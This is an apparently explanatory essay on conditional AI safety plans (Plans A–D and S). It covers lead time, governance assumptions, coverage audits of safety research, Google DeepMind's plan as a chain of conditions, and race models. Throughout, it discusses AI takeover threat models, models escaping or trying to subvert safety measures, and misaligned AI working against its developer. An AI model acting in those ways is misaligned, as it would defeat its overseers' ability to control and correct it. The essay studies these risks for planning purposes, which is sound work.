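# Lead-time and governance assumptions in conditional AI safety plans

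## The tiers of AI safety plans and what each takes for granted

AI safety plans are proposals by companies, non-profit groups and individual researchers for avoiding a catastrophe during the development of very capable AI. Most focus on preventing AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals that nobody intended gain control and people cannot take it back. The plans cover technical work, above all alignment (getting a system's goals and behaviour to match what people intend), as well as when to stop making systems more capable and for how long. Many are conditional. Their recommendations apply if the leading developer is months ahead of its rivals, if its managers are willing to slow down, or if governments cooperate.

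A plan that works only if its author gets six spare months is little help if those months aren't available. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* illustrates this problem with Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it rates as the best from any frontier company. It identifies eight conditions that must all hold for Google's plan to work, and adds that the full list is longer. If each of the eight were 90% likely and independent of the rest, all eight would hold only about 43% of the time. The essay recommends taking several actions that rest on different conditions, so that one false assumption does not make them all fail.

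### Plans A to D, and then S

Several researchers sort the plans by letter. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, set out one version in a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a US non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.)

- Plan A rests on an international agreement, chiefly between the US and China, to slow development down, with ways for each side to check that the other is not training models beyond the agreed limits.
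- Plan B has a US government that takes the risk seriously but no strong agreement. The US builds a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable systems that it can still control, and spends the lead on alignment research done largely by those systems. It works with willing AI projects and sabotages unwilling ones, Chinese projects included.
- Plan C is a race between companies with little government involvement. One or more of the companies in front are somewhat concerned about alignment, and they gather as much computing power and influence as they can in order to buy time for it later.
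- Plan D is the same race with a leading company that is not concerned. A handful of its employees are.

Lead time is how long a rival would need to reach the capability the leading developer has now. Burning the lead means spending that time on safety work, by slowing or stopping capability work until rivals catch up.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders the plans from most to least political will, meaning how much a company or government will give up to reduce the risk from AI. Plan A gives ten years for safety work, Plan B one to three years, and Plan C two to nine months. Plan D gives a small internal team a limited share of the company's computing power. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, where almost nobody is trying and he thinks it makes sense to work on political will itself. His estimates of the risk of takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan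 E.

The AI Futures Project published its own full treatment, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a long scenario in which the US and China hold back superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, from 2030 to 2040. The project explicitly presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the proposal as slowing everything down. The most detailed outside account, Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), explains that in the scenario, the US can choose among five courses in 2029: the four lettered plans and Plan S (for "shutdown"), which halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years.

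The plan names changed between the two versions. Marsh uses "burn the lead" as another name for Plan B and calls Plan C "slowdown". In the 2026 scenario, "Burn the Lead" is Plan C and Plan B is "Fight China". Plan B hardly changed. In both versions, the US widens its lead through sabotage and then uses that lead to work on safety. But a reader who sees "burn the lead" without a plan letter cannot tell whether it assumes a government with a year's lead or a company with a few weeks' lead.

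The table combines the two versions. Its range for Plan C comes from *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a reworking of a technical supplement to the scenario. The last column gives the range of odds Hamamoto reports from five of the scenario's six authors.

| Plan | Who must cooperate | Lead or slowdown assumed | Who does the safety work | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
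| A | The US and Chinese governments, then most others | No lead; about ten years of slowed progress for everyone | Developers in many countries, with their research open to outsiders | 3–15% |
| B | The US government and the developers willing to work with it | At least a year, widened by sabotage | A US effort, largely through AI systems that it can still control | 8–15% |
| C | The managers of the leading company | 1 to 12 months | The company's own staff and AI systems | 10–20%, plus 8–25% for a variant with domestic regulation |
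| D | Nobody beyond a few employees | None that the company will spend | Those few employees | 25–50% |
| S | Nearly every government with advanced chips | No lead; a halt of at least a few years | Researchers working with the models that already exist | No separate estimate |

All five authors rate Plan D as the most likely. Marsh had already judged C or D most likely and A least likely, though he ranked A as far better than the rest. He describes the gap between A and B loosely ("at least half as likely"), but he seems to mean that an agreement would cut the existential risk by at least half.

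### What the government-led plans assume

Plan A does not require any developer to have a lead. An agreement to slow down provides the time instead. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes this time as "a cautious decade spent solving alignment", and the plan also uses it to spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The plan assumes that two governments will become convinced of the danger and stay convinced. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* questions whether they would stay convinced, because presidents change, popular support for a pause may wane, and the deterrent that holds the deal together works only while both countries believe that a fast burst of AI progress would be intolerably risky. A reader who commented on the announcement questioned whether governments would be convinced in the first place. The reader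 argued that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's whole view of the problem by 2028, when most politicians do not connect AI with China in that way at all.

Plan B assumes that a government can win a race and then find a way to end it. Marsh describes four ways the race could end and likes none of them. The US could use its advantage to impose its will on China and everyone else. It could hand control to AI systems before anyone knows whether they are trustworthy. China could anticipate either move and escalate, risking a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal later, when there would be more chips to account for and less trust between them.

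Plan S requires even more of governments than Plan A. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the Plan A team called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". According to Hamamoto, the team does not recommend it because they expect even a well-run shutdown to collapse within a decade or so into another race. With capabilities frozen, alignment researchers would have had less to study, so the new race would start with less safety progress. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the opposite view from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about alignment. Soares expects people who work on alignment together with AI systems to converge on wrong answers, and values Plan A mostly for the chance that it would produce evidence frightening enough to move world leaders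 to Plan S. The two sides differ over how long a US-China deal would last and how hard alignment is. If alignment is very hard, a decade of supervised progress would bring the world closer to catastrophe.

### The assumptions of Plan C

*AI 2040* argues for Plan A, but its technical supplement on alignment addresses Plan C. In a comment under the scenario, one of the authors says this roadmap was written from a Plan C perspective, with much less lead time than Plan A would give. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote the roadmap, which has a disclaimer that it is a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than to a finished product.

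*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months before a trailing company, American or foreign, overtakes it. It also assumes that the leading company's managers will make major sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but that they lean towards going ahead and will accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The roadmap also applies to a variant in which the US government is worried enough to regulate AI companies as tightly as it can without losing to China, but will not sabotage Chinese projects.

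"Responsible" sets a low bar here, since it covers managers who would run a large risk of takeover to win. The range for the lead is also very wide. A company with twelve months could pause, work and pause again, while a company with one month would have to choose a single problem and hope it was the right one. The plan runs from preparation through a pause to handoff, when people let AI systems run further AI development and safety work.

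The roadmap warns that the resources it assumes are too small to ensure a high degree of safety, and that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". The company would sometimes proceed despite substantial risk because the outside dangers were greater, and it would not learn with much confidence how large the risk was. The roadmap also forecasts that "something much less reasonable than this plan will happen in practice".

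The people who drew up Plan C disagree about how bad it would be. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, put the chance of takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. Larsen and Greenblatt, who wrote the roadmap, are at opposite ends of the range, which may be why the sentence about the most likely outcome begins with "arguably".

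### Shlegeris's four regimes

The lettered tiers differ in who cooperates and how much time that provides. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research describes four regimes that differ in how carefully a developer applies its safety measures.

The most careful tier is the "safety case" regime. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The regime's standard is strict enough that overall risk would be minimal if every developer met it. In Shlegeris's version, the developer wants the chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment to be below 1%, and below 5% if the model is trying pretty hard to subvert the safety measures.

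Which limit is stricter depends on how likely the model is to try to escape. If a company puts that chance at 1%, and a model that does not try does not escape, the company could meet the 1% limit with almost no safeguards. The 5% limit applies to the case where the model does try, so the company would still need safeguards that work even if its trust in the model is misplaced. Above a 20% chance that the model is trying, the 1% limit is stricter, because 5% of 20% is 1%.

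Shlegeris thinks this level of caution is a useful hypothetical but probably not feasible under competitive pressure. In the "rushed reasonable developer" regime, the company means well but is in a huge hurry, so it is much less able to apply measures carefully or err on the side of caution. In the "rushed unreasonable developer" regime, the company is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them; his example is a company with ten worried employees. In the "existential war" regime, the developer is fighting an enemy, perhaps a hostile nation or AI systems themselves, and considers losing to that enemy as bad as an AI takeover, so much more aggressive choices make sense.

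The regimes only partly match the lettered plans. Safety cases fit most naturally under Plan A, and in the 2026 scenario AI research restarts under regulation built on them. Plan C's leader looks like the rushed reasonable developer. According to the roadmap, such a company would not gain much confidence about its own level of risk, so it could hardly show that it had met a 1% limit, even if it had. Plan D is close to the rushed unreasonable developer. No plan corresponds to existential war, though a Plan B that has gone wrong comes closest. Shlegeris worries that much of the field's planning is built around hopeful cases, in which "a responsible developer has a substantial lead", and he wants more work at the margin on the pessimistic ones.

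### Three assumptions that can fail separately

The phrase "a responsible developer has a substantial lead" combines two claims, that a lead exists and that whoever holds it will use it for safety. Conditional plans often also assume, without saying so, that governments will help, or at least not obstruct.

The company leading in AI capabilities may be unwilling to use its lead to slow down for safety. Shlegeris thinks it quite plausible that a clear leader would also be an irresponsible one. There may even be a selection effect, since a company that never slows down for safety has a better chance of getting ahead. If a careful company in third place slows down, that doesn't give the leader any more time. Even a leader willing to slow down needs its government to tolerate it, and a government whose policy is to beat China to superintelligence could see a voluntary pause as helping China.

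The plans depend on these assumptions to very different degrees. Plans A and S don't need a lead but depend entirely on governments. Plan B needs all three assumptions, and the government both builds the lead and decides how to use it. Plan C needs a lead and a willing company, and requires only that governments not interfere. Plan D assumes none of the three.

Lifland's estimates, which Hamamoto reproduces, give a rough idea of how much each assumption matters. For each plan, Lifland estimates the time between AI that automates coding and AI capable of takeover, and the probability of avoiding a takeover by misaligned systems. The figures are medians over better and worse ways of carrying out each plan, and he is "very much not confident" in their exact values.

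| Plan | Time from automated coding to takeover-capable AI | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 72% |
| B, with physical sabotage | About 3 years | 50% |
| C with domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| D | About 1 year | 25% |

Moving from D to C adds only about five weeks, yet it raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points. Five weeks can hardly explain that, so most of the gain presumably comes from having a leading company that cares about the problem and devotes more than a tiny share of its resources to it. Domestic regulation then adds nearly five months but only 5 points. If the estimates are roughly right, the leading company's willingness to work on the problem matters more in the lower tiers than the length of its lead, and governments make a large difference only when they agree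 with each other.

Plan A, the safest plan on the list, has an estimated 72% chance of avoiding takeover, which leaves a 28% risk. The individual authors' figures imply a risk between 19% and 30%. Greenblatt, one of those authors, had earlier estimated the risk at 7%, in October 2025. Averaging over bad implementations may explain some of the difference.

### Coverage audits

The choice of plan also affects which research looks necessary. A coverage audit helps people decide where the next researcher or grant should go. The auditor lists the lines of safety research that the field needs, looks up who is working on each, and marks those with few people or none as gaps. Looking this up is laborious but fairly mechanical. Writing the list is harder, because which research is needed depends on what one assumes will happen. In a plan-anchored audit, the auditor takes the list from a single plan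 or safety case, so the list inherits its assumptions. A list drawn from Plan C will include work to fill a pause of several months. It may well omit a low-effort safeguard that only Plan D's few employees would need, and the audit would then fail to show a gap even if nobody was working on that safeguard.

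## How checking research against a plan leaves work out

A plan-anchored audit starts two steps earlier than other coverage audits. The auditor chooses a plan and writes down the claims that must be true for it to work. The auditor then lists the research that would support those claims, checks who is doing it, and reports the gaps.

In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of a few months for safety work. It has to know roughly how far behind its rivals are to judge how long it can pause before they catch up. So the auditor lists research on estimating rivals' progress, for instance from their chip purchases and model releases, as work the plan needs. If hardly anyone is doing that research, the auditor correctly reports a gap.

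Suppose the lead is three weeks. The company would want safety work that can be done in that time, but the auditor didn't list any because no claim in Plan C requires it. The auditor checks only listed work, so nobody finds out whether anyone is doing the three-week work, and a funder who reads the report can't tell that anything is missing.

The list includes research into whether an assumption is true, such as the work on estimating rivals' progress, but it leaves out research that people would need if the assumption were false. A good plan has fallbacks, and an auditor would list the research for those too. But a fallback is really a second plan with its own claims, so the auditor is no longer working from one plan. Starting from a safety case makes the problem worse, because the list then leaves out research for a company that would never write one.

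### Six lines of research under four plans

The table shows the audit done twice on the same six lines of research, first starting from Plan C alone and then from Plans A to D together. The staffing column is invented. The entries for which plan needs which research are judgements based on the plans' descriptions, and "yes" means that the plan would be in trouble without that research.

| Research | A | B | C | D | Enough people? | Audit from C alone | Audit from A to D |
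|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting foreign data centres for breaches of an agreed limit | yes | – | – | – | no | absent | gap |
| Estimating how far behind rivals are | – | yes | yes | – | no | gap | gap |
| Safety projects written up in advance for AI systems to carry out | – | yes | yes | – | yes | covered | covered |
| Demonstrations that convince officials of the danger | yes | yes | – | – | yes | absent | covered |
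| Safeguards that a few employees can add without slowing their colleagues | – | – | – | yes | no | absent | gap |
| Safety methods packaged for other companies to adopt | yes | – | – | yes | no | absent | gap |

The auditor lists two lines of research and reports one gap when working from Plan C, but lists six and reports four gaps when working from all four plans. If a funder reads the Plan C report and pays for more people to estimate rivals' progress, the next audit from Plan C will show everything covered, even though three of the four gaps are still open. Two of those three matter under Plan D, which *AI 2040* describes as the most likely of the plans.

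Auditing research against four plans has its own drawbacks. The list is longer and isn't ranked by importance, so someone still has to judge how likely each plan's scenario is. It also omits work for Plan S and for scenarios that have no lettered plan.

### Google DeepMind's plan as a chain of conditions

The plans in the table are sketches. For a real plan with a real list of claims, the best case to look at is the one that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in April 2025: Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Michael Dickens reads it as a chain of eight conditions:

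1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to make them safe.
3. Google, or somebody, can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
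6. Google will use enough of its computing power on alignment research when it could do something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
8. AI that is strong, but short of superintelligence, can solve alignment at all.

This reading is partly right, since Shah and colleagues do assume that there will be no large jumps. They call this assumption approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities won't leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Dickens treats this as roughly the same as a predictable pace, but Shah and colleagues explicitly do not rely on any limit to how fast progress goes in calendar time, because AI systems might automate research and set off a runaway feedback loop. If the inputs grew fast enough, five years of progress could arrive in five months without breaking their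 assumption.

That makes the condition about having enough time a bigger problem for the plan than Dickens suggests. Shah and colleagues accept that such an acceleration would leave very little time to notice a problem and react. In response, they concentrate on "anytime" measures, which a developer can quickly add to its existing training process, and they would let AI systems take on more of the safety work.

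The conditions about recognising dangerous capabilities fit the half of the plan on misuse, meaning harm that a user causes on purpose. Google DeepMind adds protections against misuse only once its tests show that a model has the dangerous capability. The conditions fit the half on misalignment less well. Shah and colleagues expect that developers may soon be unable to argue that a model is too weak to do severe harm, and they describe other kinds of safety case for when that happens.

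Dickens derives the last four conditions from his claim that the plan requires AI to "bootstrap" alignment, with each system helping to align a stronger one, but that claim is too strong. Shah and colleagues write that their approach is not mainly aimed at building an AI that can do safety research, though a developer could specialise it for that purpose. They contrast it with OpenAI's focus on automating alignment research, and they see automation as a way to speed the work up. They do need AI systems to help with oversight, because they don't expect people to be able to supervise more capable systems alone, so the condition about trusting the helper still applies. The other three matter mainly if research accelerates until people can't keep up, though that may also be when a safety plan matters most.

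Dickens also writes that the whole plan fails if any one condition does, which is too strong even by his own account. He credits the plan with some breadth. Its first line of defence is to train a model with the intended goals, and its second is to limit the harm if that training fails.

His admittedly partial list omits a more vulnerable assumption. The plan leaves race dynamics and governance out of scope, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that restraint by other developers may not accomplish much if an incautious one races ahead, and that a malicious user can switch to whichever company's system has the weakest protections. An auditor working from this plan would list a lot of technical research but would have no reason to include work on what Google should do if a careless rival pulled ahead.

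The same auditor would also leave out agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which aim to prove things about software mathematically. Shah and colleagues think all three are worth investing in, but leave them out because results would take longer and they consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. That is a sensible choice for a company's main plan, but the resulting list can still be a bad one for the field.

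### What eight conditions at 90% come to

If eight conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 43% (0.9 to the eighth power) only if they are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. These eight are unlikely to be independent. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities would both leave less time to react and make the tests more likely to miss something.

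The true probability that all eight conditions hold could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It is 90% if the conditions always fail together, and 20% if no two ever do, because their eight separate 10% chances of failure then add up to 80%.

A simple model shows the effect of a shared cause. Say there is an 80% chance that AI progress is gradual, in which case each condition holds with probability 98%, and a 20% chance that it is abrupt, in which case each holds with probability 58%. Within each world the conditions are independent. Each condition is still 90% likely overall, since 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.9. But the chance that all eight hold is now

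0.8 × 0.98⁸ + 0.2 × 0.58⁸ ≈ 0.68.

This much correlation raises the plan's chances from 43% to 68%, but nearly all of that 68% comes from the case where progress is gradual. If progress is abrupt, the chance that all eight assumptions hold is about 1%, and on average three or four of them fail together.

Correlation makes a chain of conditions more likely to hold, but it also makes backups more likely to fail together. Suppose there are three actions of the kind that Dickens's "breadth-first" plans would combine, and each depends on its own condition, which is 90% likely to hold. If the conditions are independent, all three actions fail 0.1% of the time. In the two-world model, they all fail 1.5% of the time, about fifteen times as often. A backup therefore needs to depend on something that doesn't fail for the same reason as the original.

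Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. Plan C needs a company that is both ahead and willing to slow down, and the race may select against such companies. If each condition were 50% likely and the two were independent, both would hold 25% of the time. A selection effect would lower that figure, in the worst case to zero.

Dickens says in a footnote that the number of conditions in a plan is only a rough guide to what matters, which is the probability that they all hold. A plan that depends on one condition with a 40% chance of being true is slightly worse than one that depends on eight independent conditions with a 90% chance each, because the chance that all eight are true is about 43%.

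### Pessimistic assumptions hide work too

The assumptions discussed so far were mostly hopeful. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to avoid relying on hope in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and follow his plan, but wouldn't accept a delay of more than three months. He assumed no breakthroughs in alignment, no fundamental change in how models are built, no major treaty, no big new laws in the US or UK, and nobody willing to stop racing.

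He wanted the company to do at least two things. It should protect its most capable models well enough that neither thieves nor the models themselves could get a copy out. And it should make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully working against the company. That AI might then do a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year.

The plan is more optimistic than it looks. Hobbhahn pictures the US government and military protecting the project. He also hopes, among other things, that the company's leaders are trustworthy enough to use their best AI for safety research, and that international AI governance is "sufficiently good", which seems inconsistent with the absence of any major treaty. He wants developers to accept up to twice the cost in ordinary use, and up to five times in high-stakes use, to keep a model's reasoning readable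 by people. He points out that this is inconsistent too, because a company that won't pause for more than three months might not accept those costs either.

A commenter called Akash thought the assumption about governments was plausible but said it excluded much of the work that could make the US government more likely to get involved, or more useful if it did. A plan centred on government would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and people practised in explaining the risks to senior officials. It would prepare for an emergency and have proposals ready in case governments suddenly became worried. It would also say what the trailing companies should do if they could no longer catch the leader, such as merging with it to help or joining a costly push to get governments to act. Akash thought the US government was hard to predict, and cited the law passed after the September 11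 attacks as an example of how quickly its interest in a security problem can grow.

Hobbhahn replied, without defending the assumption, that he would love to see a more detailed plan that relies mainly on governance. Writing his own plan had helped him set priorities, he said, and a governance plan might do the same for governance work.

It seems right for Hobbhahn's list to leave work out, since a plan is supposed to be selective and he was asking what one company should do in a hurry. The list becomes a problem when someone uses it to decide what the whole field should work on. A plan based on a hopeful assumption leaves out the work people would need if the assumption turned out to be false. A pessimistic assumption can also lead people to neglect work that would prevent the outcome they expect. For example, if everybody who expects AGI soon also assumes that governments won't react, nobody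 briefs officials, and governments become less likely to react.

Hobbhahn wrote that plans without his top layer of measures would very likely end in catastrophe. A commenter under the post objected that a measure can be worth taking because it reduces risk, even if people could survive without it. The reply agreed and restated the claim to say that such plans would exceed the risk humanity should accept. The same objection applies to audits, because an auditor who lists only what a plan needs will leave out research that merely helps.

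The other exchange was about a world in which algorithms matter more than chips and almost anyone can train a dangerous system. One commenter argued that governance would be more or less useless there, so people should mostly ignore that world when deciding what to do. Another, who thought there was about an 80% chance that we live in that world, replied, "I don't want to just give up in 80% of cases!" The first commenter then said he wasn't hopeless about it either, and although he had proposed mostly ignoring that world, he named two things to work on in it, technical alignment and better defences against biological threats.

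### What a survey of real coverage records

An audit requires knowing who is working on what. Arb Research gathers this information in an annual review of technical AI safety. The 2025 edition organises about 800 links into research agendas. The reviewers processed every alignment paper posted to the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum (a site for technical discussion) and a year's worth of Twitter. They spent about two hours on each entry and warn that they are specialists in almost none of the work they cover.

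For many agendas, the review gives a theory of change, a general approach, and a "target case", which is often "average". Some entries also state technical assumptions. The entry on iterative alignment, which means improving models by repeatedly training on their outputs, lists many, including "things are generally smooth, relevant capabilities are harder than alignment". The reviewers estimate that this agenda occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff. None of these fields records how much lead an agenda would need, whether it needs a willing company, or what governments would have to do.

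A list of current research cannot show a gap by itself, because research that nobody does has no entry. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, gets around this by also counting agendas against thirteen problems from a list that another researcher wrote in 2023. Twenty-nine agendas address the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, and three address the problem "Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first". None addresses the possibility that any plan good enough to prevent catastrophe would be too complex for people to check, a gap that is visible only because the problem was already on the 2023 list.

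The count of three agendas doesn't show that the field has almost ignored careless competitors. The count doesn't measure people or money, and Arb Research's survey leaves out policy, misuse and security, where much of the work on competitors would be.

### Planning from assumptions

RAND, a US research organisation that advises the military, worked on a version of this problem around the end of the Cold War. The US Army wanted plans for up to thirty years ahead, and the usual method of extrapolating trends to a single most likely future no longer made sense. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, described a method that starts from an existing plan and looks for the ways it could break. It has five steps:

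1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. Many are implicit, and people find them only through study. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, the later book on the method, calls them load-bearing.
2. Decide which of them are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event before the end of the planning period would make them false. No one has to predict that the event will happen.
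3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which are meant to prevent the assumption from failing, or to cause it to fail if that would be better.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the failure. The planners imagine a plausible world where the assumption has already failed, plan again for that world, and see what they would wish they had done beforehand.

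Here is roughly what the method gives for Plan C.

| What Plan C assumes | How it could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader is 1 to 12 months ahead | A rival steals the model or catches up by itself | Twice running, a rival matches the leader's newest model within weeks | Tighten security | Package safety methods so that the rival can adopt them |
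| The managers will slow down | Investors press them, or new managers take over | They weaken a written promise to pause | Have them agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause | Prepare safeguards that a few employees can add without slowing colleagues |
| The government will not interfere | Officials see a pause as a gift to China | Officials tell the company to keep going | Brief officials before any pause | Prepare to continue the safety work inside a government project |
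| No international agreement arrives | An incident frightens several governments | Governments begin to negotiate over inspections | Work out how to inspect foreign data centres | Draft a version of the plan for a much longer slowdown |

The shaping action for the managers comes from Hobbhahn, who considers such an agreement the most important part of a company's safety culture if there isn't time to build the rest. A shaping action can also aim to make an assumption fail, and the last row shows why this matters. Plan C assumes there will be no agreement, but its supporters would mostly be glad if there were one.

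This table includes all three gaps that the audit from Plan C alone missed: packaged safety methods, safeguards for a few employees, and inspections of foreign data centres. The auditor could find them without looking beyond Plan C, by asking what people would want if each assumption were false, or what might make it false. Asking these questions adds perhaps a day to an audit, which seems worthwhile.

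The method has weaknesses here. Dewar and colleagues say that a signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake, but the signpost for the lead is poor because AI companies have reasons to hide their progress. They also find the method more useful for mature plans, because the trade-offs that reveal what a plan depends on are harder to see when the plan is tentative or has no resource limits, and the roadmap for Plan C is a very rough draft. There is also little proof that the method improves outcomes. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term could prove it, and their evidence is mostly that Army planners found the method useful.

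### Starting from several scenarios

The other remedy is to start with several futures and ask what each would require. Governments and think tanks already do this for policy. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios the office first developed in 2023 to help policymakers. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, that officials can use to test their policies.

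Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply the idea to research. They belong to the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they sort about 400 research questions by four scenarios:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.
- US National Project: the US government races to build the most advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
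- Light-Touch: private companies carry on with little government intervention, much as they do now.
- Threat of Sabotage: countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

Barnett and Scher favour a halt and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous", but they also list research that would make those three somewhat safer or help the world move from them to a halt. An auditor who checked research only against the plan for a halt would miss some of this work. Barnett and Scher mark each of their most important questions with the strategies it helps with. The question about trends in the computing power that frontier AI needs is marked for all four. The question of which safety research to have ready for AI systems to carry out is marked for the National Project and Light-Touch, but not for the halt.

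Dickens calls this the broadest published plan. He also reads the halt as depending on the fewest conditions and having several ways to succeed. Barnett and Scher don't describe the halt that way, and they list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. By Dickens's own standard, a few unlikely conditions could be worse than many likely ones.

They still give more space to the scenarios they prefer. The halt gets about sixteen pages and the National Project about fifteen, while Light-Touch gets seven, although they describe it as close to the current world. They say they spend less time on Light-Touch and Threat of Sabotage because neither looks stable or safe enough. Instability is a reason to expect Light-Touch to end, but a lot of AI development could happen before it does.

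The four scenarios differ mainly in what governments do. The leading company under Light-Touch can be careful or careless, so Plans C and D both fall under that scenario. The scenarios therefore give an auditor no reason to look for safeguards that a few employees could add at a careless company. Finding those safeguards would require splitting Light-Touch by how careful the leading company is.

Comparing several scenarios shows, as a single plan can't, that the same work can help in one future and do harm in another. Security is the clearest example. Under Plan C, better security protects the lead, so an audit based on that plan would count any improvement in security as progress. But Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario is stable only if security is strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and weak enough for rival countries to see each other's progress and interfere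 with it. An auditor who also considered that scenario would have to ask how much security is needed, and against whom.

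## How a lead over rivals becomes time for safety work

Plan C treats a lead as something a company can protect and then use for safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal account of why a lead helps, models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on precautions. In this model, which does not include time, a lead helps because the team in front can be more careful and still win.

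### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

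Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. If it goes just below, it wins and succeeds with probability of about s − Δ, so undercutting is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader then succeeds with probability s. Undercutting therefore pays when

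s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e.

So the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, capped at 1. The second team could gain by undercutting the leader if s were any higher. Since the leader is already winning at this level, lowering s would only add risk.

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1, for an expected payoff just under 0.1, compared with 0.06 if it stayed behind. Halving enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's choice to s = 0.5, the same increase that doubling the lead would produce.

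Armstrong and colleagues give a short verbal argument for this result, and the algebra confirms it with one qualification. If both teams choose simultaneously, lower safety levels are also stable, down to s = Δ. But those outcomes require the second team to choose a level of risk that it would regret if it won. If both teams start out careful and gradually cut their precautions, as the paper suggests might happen in a race, they stop at Δ/e.

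The model also gives an average risk over many possible races. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, where a larger µ means that skill matters more compared with skimping on safety. With n teams, and µ no larger than e, the average chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ equals e, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when more teams compete.

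If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the two-team figure falls from 67% to 50%. This is awkward for Plan C, which needs the company to estimate its rivals' progress. But the extra risk comes from races that turn out to be close. In the two-team case, a leader that learns it is ahead by more than half of e will choose more safety than if it didn't know. Secrecy also has a drawback outside the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

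### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies by assuming that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that knowledge of capabilities is either perfect or absent, and that everyone knows what a given level of safety will achieve. The model also leaves out time, which matters more for Plan C. Δ isn't measured in months, and the leader doesn't use it up. Teams in the model also simply choose how safe to be, whereas nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, and the company would need the time to find out.

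*To regulate or not* (2019) adds speed to a race model. Each team has to complete a number of development steps, and teams that follow safety procedures use extra resources and move more slowly than teams that ignore them. The difference in speed gives a rough idea of the head start a careful team needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful development takes 12 months and a careless rival works 1.5 times as fast. The rival needs 8 months, so the careful team needs a head start of more than 4 months to finish first, or more than 6 months if the rival is twice as fast. The model's main weakness here is that the risk falls only on the team that ignores safety, whereas an AI takeover would harm everyone.

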